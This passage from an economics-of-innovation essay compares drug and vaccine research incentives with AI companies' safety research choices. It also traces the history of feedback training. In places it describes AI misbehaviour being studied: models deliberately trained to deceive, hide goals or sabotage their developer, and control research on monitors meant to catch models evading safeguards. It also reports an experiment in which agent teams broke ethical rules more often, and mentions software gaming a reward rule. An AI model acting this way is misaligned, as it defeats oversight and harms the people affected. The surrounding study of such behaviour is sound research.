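Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a far smaller response. They used drug revenues from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. To separate cause from effect, they relied on the part of revenue predicted by population, national income and deaths from each type of disease. A market 10 per cent larger attracted about 2.3 per cent more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. One more drug required about $2.5 billion of additional revenue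 over a drug's lifetime. Across their various methods, the elasticity ranged from 0.03 to 0.32.

Much of the gap between the elasticities of 4 and 0.23 comes from how each study defines a market. Acemoglu and Linn's potential market changes only with the number and income of people in each age group. Actual drug use grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in this potential market. Dividing their elasticity of 3.8 by this ratio gives an elasticity of about 0.9 with respect to the actual market. The conversion is rough, partly because the new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

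Rising costs may account for some of what remains. Dubois and colleagues model a market that companies keep entering until nobody makes a profit. If each of *N* drugs costs *K* to develop and almost nothing to manufacture, total revenue equals *N × K*, so doubling revenue doubles the number of drugs if *K* stays fixed. An elasticity below 1 therefore means that *K* rises as the market grows, perhaps because companies run out of easy ideas or need larger trials to show that a drug beats its rivals. Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity of 4 would imply falling costs, which seems wrong for this industry, but the objection is much weaker after the conversion above. Their data also cover a later period and countries with lower profit margins than the United States, and either difference could have weakened the response.

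More importantly for AI safety, Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories within each five-year period, so their large figure describes how companies divided research among categories. When they stopped controlling for changes that affected all categories at once, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell to 0.22. Its closeness to Dubois and colleagues' 0.23 is a coincidence, because Dubois and colleagues did control for such changes. Ageing may have redirected drug research much more than it expanded it, although the lower figure also reflects other changes over those thirty years.

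### Vaccine trials after three policy changes

A larger market might lead companies to search for new science, or just to finish products they had set aside. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, tried to distinguish these effects by following vaccines through patents, animal tests, human trials and approval.

She studied three American policies that made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by certain childhood vaccines, which shielded the manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 the government's disease-control agency recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. All three policies were meant to get existing vaccines to more people. Research on the affected diseases did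 not increase before the policies began, so the policies were probably not a response to promising new products.

Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 human trials a year for each affected disease. Afterward, they started 1.2 to 1.3 more a year than expected from trials of vaccines against other diseases, an increase equal to about 2.5 times the earlier rate. Each additional dollar of expected annual revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on research. Approvals also rose, but only once a policy was at least seven years old, about the time a vaccine takes to get from human trials to approval.

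Most of the early response seems to have used science that companies already had. Trials increased within about a year, and nearly all of the increase over the first three years came from companies that already sold a vaccine. People in the industry confirmed to Finkelstein that companies routinely shelve projects after animal tests when a product looks unprofitable. She found no clear rise in animal tests or patents, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. The working-paper version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes the response as the commercialisation of existing technology.

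Her evidence that demand prompted trials is stronger than her evidence that it failed to prompt new science. The policies were associated with about 0.2 more company patents a year for each disease. That increase is large compared with the average of 0.27 across all the diseases, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Inventors patent relatively little vaccine research, so patent counts may have missed some of it. A company deciding whether to start basic research has to guess what health policy will be more than a decade later, so a larger or more dependable reward might have prompted more of it.

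Finishing a shelved product can be worth a lot. In 2003 the FDA approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978. It was 85 per cent effective in healthy adults, compared with 58 per cent for the best older vaccine. Finkelstein credits the Medicare policy with the spray and values the improvement at $4.3 billion a year or more, whereas the policy's direct effect on vaccination was worth at most $2.7 billion. Her estimate assumed that older people would soon be using the spray, but the FDA licensed it only for people under 50, so the true benefit was probably much smaller. Existing hepatitis B vaccines already worked about 95 per cent of the time, and she judges the additional research, which cost about $20 million a year, a wasteful contest for market share.

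### Public research grants

The shelved products depended on earlier research. In Finkelstein's data, companies ran more than 99 per cent of vaccine trials but filed 60 per cent of the patents, and non-profit organisations filed the rest. The main public funder of such work is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for 28 per cent of the country's medical research in 2008.

The effect of public research is hard to measure because public and private money may both flow to a field that has just become promising. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) identifies nearly random variation in funding that results from the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each NIH institute, such as the one for cancer, must fund applications in order of their scientific ranking until its money runs out. The last applications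 to get funding are much like the first to miss out, so luck largely determines which research fields get more money near the cut-off.

Suppose five cancer applications about cell signalling (how cells communicate) fall near the funding cut-off, and each asks for $2 million. If funding near the cut-off is random, half of them, or 2.5, should succeed on average and bring in $5 million. If only two succeed, the field gets $1 million less than expected. If a second field also has five applications near the cut-off and three succeed, it gets $1 million more than expected. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether fields that received such windfalls later produced more patents.

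An additional $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The count includes all private patents in the same area of research, whether or not they cited NIH work, so it would not have risen if public money had only replaced company spending. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was for. This gives a rough measure of the knowledge spillovers that discourage companies from funding such research themselves.

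Unlike the TRACES teams, Azoulay and colleagues started from grants, including the many that led nowhere, so their study is better evidence for technical opportunity. SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, reports a related count by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Of 365,380 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2007, about 31 per cent produced research that private patents cited, and about 8 per cent led directly to patents. But turning a patent into a medicine takes much more work, and a few patents account for most of the value.

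### Treatments that take a long time to prove

Even a large market may attract little research if proving that a treatment works takes many years. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in cancer in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*. Patients with late-stage cancer often live only a short time, so researchers soon learn whether a drug extends their lives. Testing a drug that treats early-stage cancer or prevents cancer may require following people for much longer. Late-stage drugs therefore cost less to develop and leave the company more time to sell them under patent, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*.

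Budish and colleagues concluded from several kinds of evidence that companies shift research away from slow projects, and that the resulting loss of years of life appears large. Having fewer early-stage drugs would not be enough to show this, because the science could just be harder.

They suggest two causes. Companies may be less patient than society should be, and patents last for a fixed term, usually 20 years from filing, much of which may pass before a drug goes on sale. Suppose two drugs would each earn $500 million a year, but one needs 5 years of testing after filing and the other needs 15. The quick drug would earn $7.5 billion under patent and the slow one $2.5 billion, even if the slow one would save more lives. A longer patent for the slow drug would fix this, but it would have little effect on a company whose shareholders refuse to wait.

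Budish and colleagues also analyse research subsidies and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumour shrinkage, that stand in for survival. Surrogate endpoints shorten trials, so impatient companies wait less time for returns and lose less of their patent term before the drug is sold. They can also mislead, because some drugs shrink tumours without lengthening lives.

Safety techniques against slow harms face a similar difficulty. A customer can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot insults people, but would have to wait five years to learn whether a change to the chatbot makes heavy users less lonely five years later. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Customers are therefore likely to favour protection against harms that show up quickly, even when they care about slow harms too.

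### Diseases of the poor

Demand is weakest when the people who need a medicine cannot pay for it. Invest in Results' *Saving Lives through Advance Market Commitments* quotes Ruth Levine of the Hewlett Foundation as explaining that poor countries typically wait until a vaccine's patents expire and generic manufacturers bring the price down. They eventually get older products that rich countries wanted, but waiting does not produce treatments for a disease like sleeping sickness, a deadly parasitic infection that mostly affects poor people in rural Africa.

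Since around 2000, non-profit product development partnerships have worked on some of these diseases. A partnership raises money from foundations and governments, which it does not have to earn back, and pays companies and universities to do parts of the work. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which Médecins Sans Frontières and several research institutes founded in 2003, searched through old compounds and found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had abandoned in the 1980s. The initiative tested it in human trials with the French company Sanofi, and in 2018 European regulators endorsed it as the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness.

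The health charity PATH and the World Health Organization formed another partnership, funded by the Gates Foundation, to fight the type of meningitis that caused most large epidemics south of the Sahara. An Indian manufacturer developed a vaccine with them and sold it for less than 50 cents a dose. Burkina Faso began mass vaccination in 2010, and that type of meningitis has since almost disappeared from the region.

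Sales could not have repaid the cost of either product, so these cases come close to showing the effect of mission commitment alone. But both are well-known successes, so we can learn little from them about how often such projects fail. Fexinidazole was also another shelved product. Commercial chemists had already made the molecule, and philanthropic funders paid for the trials that Hoechst had no financial reason to run.

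Donors can also create the missing demand through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set standard. Without such a promise, once a company has developed a vaccine and built a factory, a buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. The company will still sell, because it cannot get its earlier spending back. A company that foresees this may never start. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how a commitment avoids it by fixing the terms before the company invests.

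The pilot was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis in young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion, and experts set the standard that a vaccine had to meet. Companies then offered to supply part of the 200 million doses a year that poor countries would eventually need. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, 15 per cent of the need, secured 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. It had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund added another $3.50 a dose until the company's share ran out, after about 64 million doses. The company then had to supply the rest of its 300 million doses without the added payment. A company received nothing if its vaccine failed or no country wanted it.

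Ten years later, there were three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). The commitment itself accounts for fewer of those lives, because some of these children would have got a vaccine without it.

Critics argue that the money mainly bought a supply of vaccines that companies were developing anyway. The dates support this claim for the first two vaccines. Donors launched the commitment in 2007, and European regulators approved the vaccines from GSK and Pfizer in 2009. Human trials usually take seven or eight years, so both vaccines must have been well into development before the commitment existed, and both companies could expect large sales in rich countries. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived about a decade later and was meant for poor countries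 from the start, so the commitment is more likely to have prompted its development. But PATH and the Gates Foundation also funded that development directly, and it is hard to say which money mattered more.

Securing supply was valuable in its own right, because a buyer can also exploit a company's investment in a factory for poor countries' doses once it is built. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design depends heavily on how far along a product is in development. A donor can contract for a definite number of doses when a vaccine is nearly ready. If the vaccine is only an idea, nobody knows which company will succeed or what a dose will cost, so the reward has to cover the risk of failure. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) compare the pilot with similar contracts that the American government used for covid-19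 vaccines. They think such commitments are very promising but have to be accompanied by other measures.

### Accidents and lawsuits

The 1986 compensation fund suggests that protecting companies from lawsuits encourages research, but the evidence is mixed. Finkelstein compares how many trials companies started per year in 1983–1986 and in 1996–1999 for vaccines the fund covered. The number rose from 0.5 to 2.25 for whooping cough and from 0.25 to 2.75 for diphtheria and tetanus, but only from 0.5 to 0.75 for polio, and it stayed at 0.25 for measles, mumps and rubella. The two large increases are probably largely the same trials. Companies often combine the whooping cough vaccine with the one for diphtheria and tetanus, and she counted a combined trial under each disease.

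Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied the opposite situation, in which the makers of medical devices suddenly face more concern about risk. In late 2009 the American press reported that CT scanners, which use X-rays to build images of the body, had exposed patients to far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo found that inventors responded with more technologies to reduce this risk, and that companies brought out more new products. Companies faced pressure from the regulator as well as from patients and hospitals. The paper's appendix shows that the FDA began to take much longer to approve radiation devices than comparable ones. Slower approval alone would have reduced the number of new products, which makes the increase more impressive.

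Innovation in medical implants, by contrast, fell. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. Other suppliers saw that they too might have to defend expensive lawsuits over products they had not designed. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that this risk to suppliers caused a large fall in implant innovation but had no significant effect on patents for the plastics themselves.

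The difference probably depends on which company bears the risk and what it can do about it. A scanner manufacturer can design a machine that uses less radiation and charge hospitals more for it. But suppose a chemical company earns $1 million a year selling plastic to implant makers and expects those sales to bring $5 million a year in legal costs. It cannot redesign the implant, so its cheapest way to reduce the risk is to stop selling to implant makers. They then lose a material they need, and patients lose implants that would have been worth the risk. The chemical company keeps inventing plastics because nearly all its customers are in other industries.

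Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical-device companies and found that those facing lawsuits introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same type of device. Patenting did not slow down, and the lawsuits did not affect other types of device. Galasso and Luo also found signs that litigation led companies to develop safer devices. Some of the missing products may therefore have been dangerous ones, so a count of new products would overstate the harm done by liability.

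Companies also choose which kind of safety to develop. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, point out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how much they protect a company in court. A hospital may pay more for a scanner that uses less radiation, which raises *s*. An automatic log of every dose might attract few buyers but could be useful evidence at a trial, which raises *e*. A company that fears lawsuits more than lost sales has a reason to build the log first, even if lower radiation would prevent more harm.

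## Which safety research do AI companies choose to do?

AI companies choose which kinds of safety to work on. They publish part of this work, so outsiders can see roughly which areas companies favor and compare those choices with what they would expect from each driver.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. It sorts the papers into eleven research areas by best fit, then discusses how work in each area might affect a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

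The table condenses their reasoning. A "misaligned" model is one inclined to act in ways its developer does not intend.

| Area | Papers | Reasons to pursue it | Reasons to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes models more helpful and less offensive | Some methods need years more research |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models | Customers barely notice it, and it could hasten regulation |
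| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Opens up higher-stakes uses | Can lower peak performance |
| Danger tests | 9 (11%) | Regulators increasingly require them | Failing a test harms a company's reputation |
| Curbing models' pursuit of power | 3 (4%) | Liability for serious accidents | Could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Fewer false answers | Some of the work is very theoretical |
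| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Few in the near term | Speculative, and may produce less capable systems |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law and with arguing that a model is safe | Does not make models more useful |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 (1%) | Few in the near term | Alarming publicity, new regulation, evidence of negligence |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | AI agents will need to work together | Hard to say who is to blame for a failure |
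| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Could allow use of models that may be misaligned | Suggests that a company distrusts its own models |

The top four areas contain 69 of the 80 papers, and a company could expect some commercial or regulatory return from each of them. Feedback training, for example, makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because customers hardly see it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than incentives do. Companies have reason to design danger tests that their own models will pass, so a large number of papers on these tests does not guarantee that the tests are demanding.

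Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their incentive analysis, although concern about large-scale risks was an important motive in founding all three companies. They could not tell how such values would affect the choice between research areas, and they thought profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. In terms of the adoption inequality, they considered *s* and *e* but not *m*. So if companies later did research that the incentives discouraged, either something else motivated them or the forecast was wrong about the incentives.

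### The forecast and what happened

Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to remain weak for research on deliberately misaligned test models, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They warned that all three might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

Researchers build misaligned test models by training them to deceive people or pursue a hidden goal, and then check whether safety techniques can detect or remove the fault. At least seven of the 56 entries listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* from January 2025 to July 2026 explicitly involve such models. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden objective to study how well audits work. In another, researchers released dozens of models with hidden behaviours so that others could compare auditing methods.

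Most of the increase from one paper in 80 to one entry in eight comes from changing what is counted. The same blog lists 15 items from the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and two of those were about deliberately deceptive models, which is also roughly one in eight. The share at Anthropic barely changed, but the number of such items rose from less than one a year to more than four. The list may be less complete for the early years.

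The forecasters said that Anthropic might continue this research even against its commercial interests. Other companies appear to do less of it, though OpenAI studied in 2025 how training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave more widely. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes nearly two years of research by Google DeepMind's main team on existential risk. It mentions no deliberately misaligned test models, but it also says that much of the team's work is unpublished. Because the companies face broadly similar customers and regulators, the difference is some evidence that mission commitment, or at least the interests of particular researchers, affects which research they do.

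A more practical explanation is that a company that audits its models before release needs to know whether the audits work. The surest way to find out is to try them on a model with a known fault, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with models it had trained to sabotage the company. Such models may therefore have become useful for product decisions, which the 2024 analysis did not predict. This would explain why Anthropic does more of this research than before, but not why it started.

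The forecast for multi-agent safety was partly wrong. This area covers harm that arises when AI systems interact, for example by colluding on prices. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between much simpler trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market. Google DeepMind researchers have since published two frameworks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) discusses how to design markets in which agents trade with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), published three months later, argues that human-level general AI might first appear as a network of specialised agents, and proposes confining such networks to controlled markets with audits and reputation systems.

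Anthropic's contribution, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is an experiment that compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks. The teams acted as either a consultancy or a software company. They were better at meeting their business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. People who rated a sample of the results without knowing which came from teams found the same gap. The paper is the only one of Anthropic's 56 entries that is clearly about multi-agent safety.

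These papers are an increase from the earlier count of zero, but that count was too low. DeepMind already had a team working on multi-agent systems and had published tests of cooperation between agents. Delaney and colleagues knew this, but their search rules excluded the earlier papers, for instance because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

Funding is better evidence that interest in multi-agent safety has grown. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced that the company, two charitable funders, a British government agency and Google's philanthropic arm would give outside researchers up to $10 million. The company expects millions of agents from different organisations to interact soon, and says that most safety tests still examine models in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the partners, predicts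 in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* that market forces will solve some of these problems and neglect others. One reason to share the cost of such research is that its findings also benefit organisations that did not fund it. More capable agents have also given the research a practical purpose that it lacked in 2022. Demand may now grow, since three of the most prominent recent safety incidents involved several agents, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

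Companies have done little research on safety by design, much as forecast. Safety by design means building systems whose structure gives strong grounds for expecting them to be safe, ideally a mathematical proof, instead of relying on tests of a finished model, which may not cover enough. None of Anthropic's 56 entries strictly qualifies. OpenAI has worked on sparse models, which could be easier to understand. Google DeepMind (2025) described a training method called MONA that rewards a model for short-term steps so that people can follow its longer plans. Both still rely on deep learning, which safety-by-design researchers hope to replace. Shah and Farquhar also report theoretical work on agency, including a proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world. Delaney and colleagues count this sort of theory as safety by design, so companies are still doing some research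 in the area.

Companies would be expected to neglect safe-by-design systems if demand or technical opportunity drove their research, because nobody is paying for these systems and nobody yet knows how to build a competitive one. The neglect is weak evidence that mission commitment doesn't drive research choices, since committed researchers may doubt that the approach will work in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that long championed the theory of agency, moved away from it because of that doubt. The British government had put £59 million into the proof-based version of safe-by-design research.

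The forecast also listed areas likely to grow, and one of them, control, grew quickly. Control research develops safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to evade them. For example, a weaker but trusted model might check code written by a stronger one. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024, but thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Anthropic has since published methods for testing such safeguards and a benchmark of cases that monitoring systems miss. Google DeepMind has published a control plan and built monitors for agents it uses internally.

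Shah and Farquhar say that their team began practical work on monitoring because it might soon be needed. Better models made this technique cheaper, which is how technical opportunity usually works in the adoption inequality, but they also increased the harm that a safeguard might prevent. That raises *m* for a developer that cares about the harm, and possibly *s* and *e* as well. A safety technique can therefore appear soon after a capability advance even if technical opportunity isn't the main driver.

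The team's papers also don't show why it moved towards commercial products, since commercial pressure and concern about future risks would lead to the same research. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with Gemini's developers. An outsider might attribute this change to commercial pressure. Shah and Farquhar say the reason is that current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, which might arrive soon.

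Overall, the evidence suggests that incentives best explain which areas of safety research are large, and that new capabilities best explain where work has grown. Mission commitment is most persuasive as an explanation for Anthropic's research on test models, which the company continued even though it looked commercially unattractive.

### Research beyond the companies

Safety research has also grown quickly elsewhere. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent (999 papers) in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found an increase from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. In both counts, the share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Capable chatbots had recently given researchers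 much more to study, but funding and public concern were growing at the same time, so the timing does not show which of these drove the increase.

Organisations and funders dedicated to safety are linked to a shrinking share of the conference papers, even if the leading AI companies are counted as such organisations. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a visible link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, while their share fell from 56 to 16 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search covered only affiliations on the first page and the start of the acknowledgements.

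Mission-driven funding therefore cannot directly explain most of the recent papers. It may have mattered more early on, by supporting work that persuaded other researchers that the subject was worth studying. This funding is also very concentrated. Across all years, 120 papers credit the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and no more than ten credit any other charitable funder.

Conference researchers mostly choose the same topics as the companies. In Silva's count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72 per cent of safety papers. Papers in the areas that companies neglected are rare at conferences too. In eight years, the three main conferences accepted 45 papers on multi-agent safety, nine on control and only five on deliberately misaligned test models, fewer than Anthropic listed in nineteen months. Some work in these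 areas appears only in workshops, preprints and blog posts, but there is little sign that universities are doing the neglected research on a large scale.

Language models sorted the papers in both counts by reading titles and abstracts. Silva checked this by repeating part of the work with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85 per cent of the time on whether the concern was central to the paper. Much of the agreement on the second question could have been luck, because it scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person who reviewed 131 disagreements sided with the original label in 96.

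Errors of this kind are far too small to explain the overall rise, but the figures for small areas could be quite inaccurate. For example, Silva found 11 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, while the three-conference count has 55. Different years and conferences explain some of that gap, and different definitions probably explain more. The two counts are also not fully independent, because both relied on closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

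### Harms that appear after release

Companies publish much less about what happens once people use their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in deployed systems.

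Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with a set of high-risk topics that included medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found six company papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery. None covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots, even though families had already sued over such harms.

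Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, together with a belief among researchers that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. Commercial incentives are a plausible cause, since a company that documents how its product harms people may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. But they don't explain why the universities' figure was only 6 per cent, because universities had no product to protect. Part of the explanation must be that companies don't share the usage data outsiders would need. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they probably miss some relevant work.

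The pattern fits the demand account's prediction that protection for outsiders will lag. It also fits a version of mission commitment in which researchers care most about severe and distant harms. Publication records cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that a company will publish research on models' hidden goals before research on lonely users.

### Staff and money

Figures for staff and spending are much rougher than paper counts. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated from company staffing that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson describes investment in safety roles as tiny compared with spending on making the systems more powerful.

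The number of safety staff at an AI company depends heavily on who is counted. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, describes safety research as the shared work of many teams, not only the dedicated ones. Google DeepMind likewise spreads its work on severe risks across many teams. A count that includes the engineers who build misuse filters and monitor accounts could easily be several times larger than one limited to specialist researchers.

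Grants to outsiders are easier to measure, and they are small. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. The multi-agent fund offers up to $10 million from all its backers. By comparison, the computing needed to train one leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024. These grants reveal little about what the companies spend internally, which could be far more.

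### Unpublished and unused work

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A paper on defending a model against attack may help attackers, and a method that makes models both safer and more capable may help rivals. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's recent effort on overseeing very capable models went into unpublished experiments, and that most of its work on safeguards against severe risks is also unpublished. A researcher who had joined OpenAI's alignment team wrote in *Announcing: OpenAI’s Alignment Research Blog* that the company had more safety research than expected, but that much of it had no suitable venue.

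Changes in publishing habits can therefore look like changes in effort. A new blog makes more results visible even if nobody does more research. Counting only the items on Anthropic's main research page would miss many of those on its separate alignment blog. Conversely, Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons. Their collection contains only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies routinely use both.

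A paper is also evidence that a technique is being developed, not that companies have adopted it. The largest area in the 2024 study includes both feedback training, which developers use in ordinary chatbots, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge. Debate was far from ready for use in products.

Google DeepMind's interpretability work shows how much the research a company publishes can differ from the research it uses. In 2024 the team focused on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate a model's internal activity into meaningful concepts. It tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some of that effort went into probes, which are simpler tools for detecting signs of a particular behaviour in a model's internal activity. Probes now help protect Gemini against misuse. Installing them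 required changes to many parts of Google's systems, and a count of papers would barely reflect that work.

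## Do customers pay for safer AI?

Better human feedback was the largest area in the 2024 count of company papers. Its main technique is feedback training (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This safety technique succeeded, and its history shows what customers contributed and at which stage.

### From safety project to product

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can under a rule a programmer wrote. It is hard to write a good rule for a task like cleaning a table, and if the rule is slightly wrong, the software can score well without doing what anybody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written rule with people's judgements.

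Their method is a loop. A person watches two clips of the software's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every clip a score *r* that predicts these choices:

**P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))**

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. With a two-point lead, it is 88 per cent. The software is then trained using the reward model's scores, so people need to give their opinions only occasionally, and the process repeats with clips of the software's new behaviour.

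The reward model made the method affordable. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Training software to play an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage. Earlier researchers had also trained software on human ratings, but for far simpler tasks.

No customer had asked for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no product to sell in 2017, when its *Learning from human preferences* presented the method as the work of its safety team and DeepMind's. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the method to run into trouble with very capable systems, and wanted a working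 version partly so that people could study and fix those problems.

Mission commitment therefore explains why these researchers did the work in 2017, but the technique might exist today even without that commitment. Academic researchers were already working in the same direction, and Christiano himself thinks someone would have developed it eventually.

The pace of the next stage depended on what was technically possible. In mid-2017 OpenAI built a prototype using language models of an older design, but the results were too weak to justify a larger effort. A bigger team finished its first project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up produced results that seemed good enough for a product.

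By 2022, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text and often ignored what its users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and to rank the models' answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers and rankings to produce InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

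The alignment tax was small. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing used for GPT-3. The first versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the feedback training recovered most of the loss. In the adoption inequality, feedback training was likely to raise *s* and had a low *c*, so a developer with no interest in safety would have had reason to adopt it. OpenAI gave some customers an early version in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default a year later. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the release as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product.

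InstructGPT improved most over GPT-3 where a customer would notice. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced toxic text about 25 per cent less often than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. These differences may partly reflect how hard each problem is, since the researchers did want to reduce bias. But they also note that their training requests came from customers, who are not the only people a model affects.

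People disagree about how much money feedback training has made. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which became a huge success after its release in November 2022. A commenter on Christiano's account credits feedback training with most of that success and compares ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replies that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thinks the chat format and easy access mattered more, because few people had noticed how good the models already were. The disagreement matters for judging whether safety research sped up AI in general, but it matters less for explaining adoption, because *c* was so low that even a modest gain in *s* would have been enough.

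By 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were also using the technique. Adoption by Anthropic and Google is weak evidence that it spread because of demand, since two of the 2017 authors had co-founded Anthropic and three others had worked at Google's DeepMind. Meta had no such connection, so its adoption is better evidence that developers wanted the technique because it was useful.

### When users prefer the less safe version

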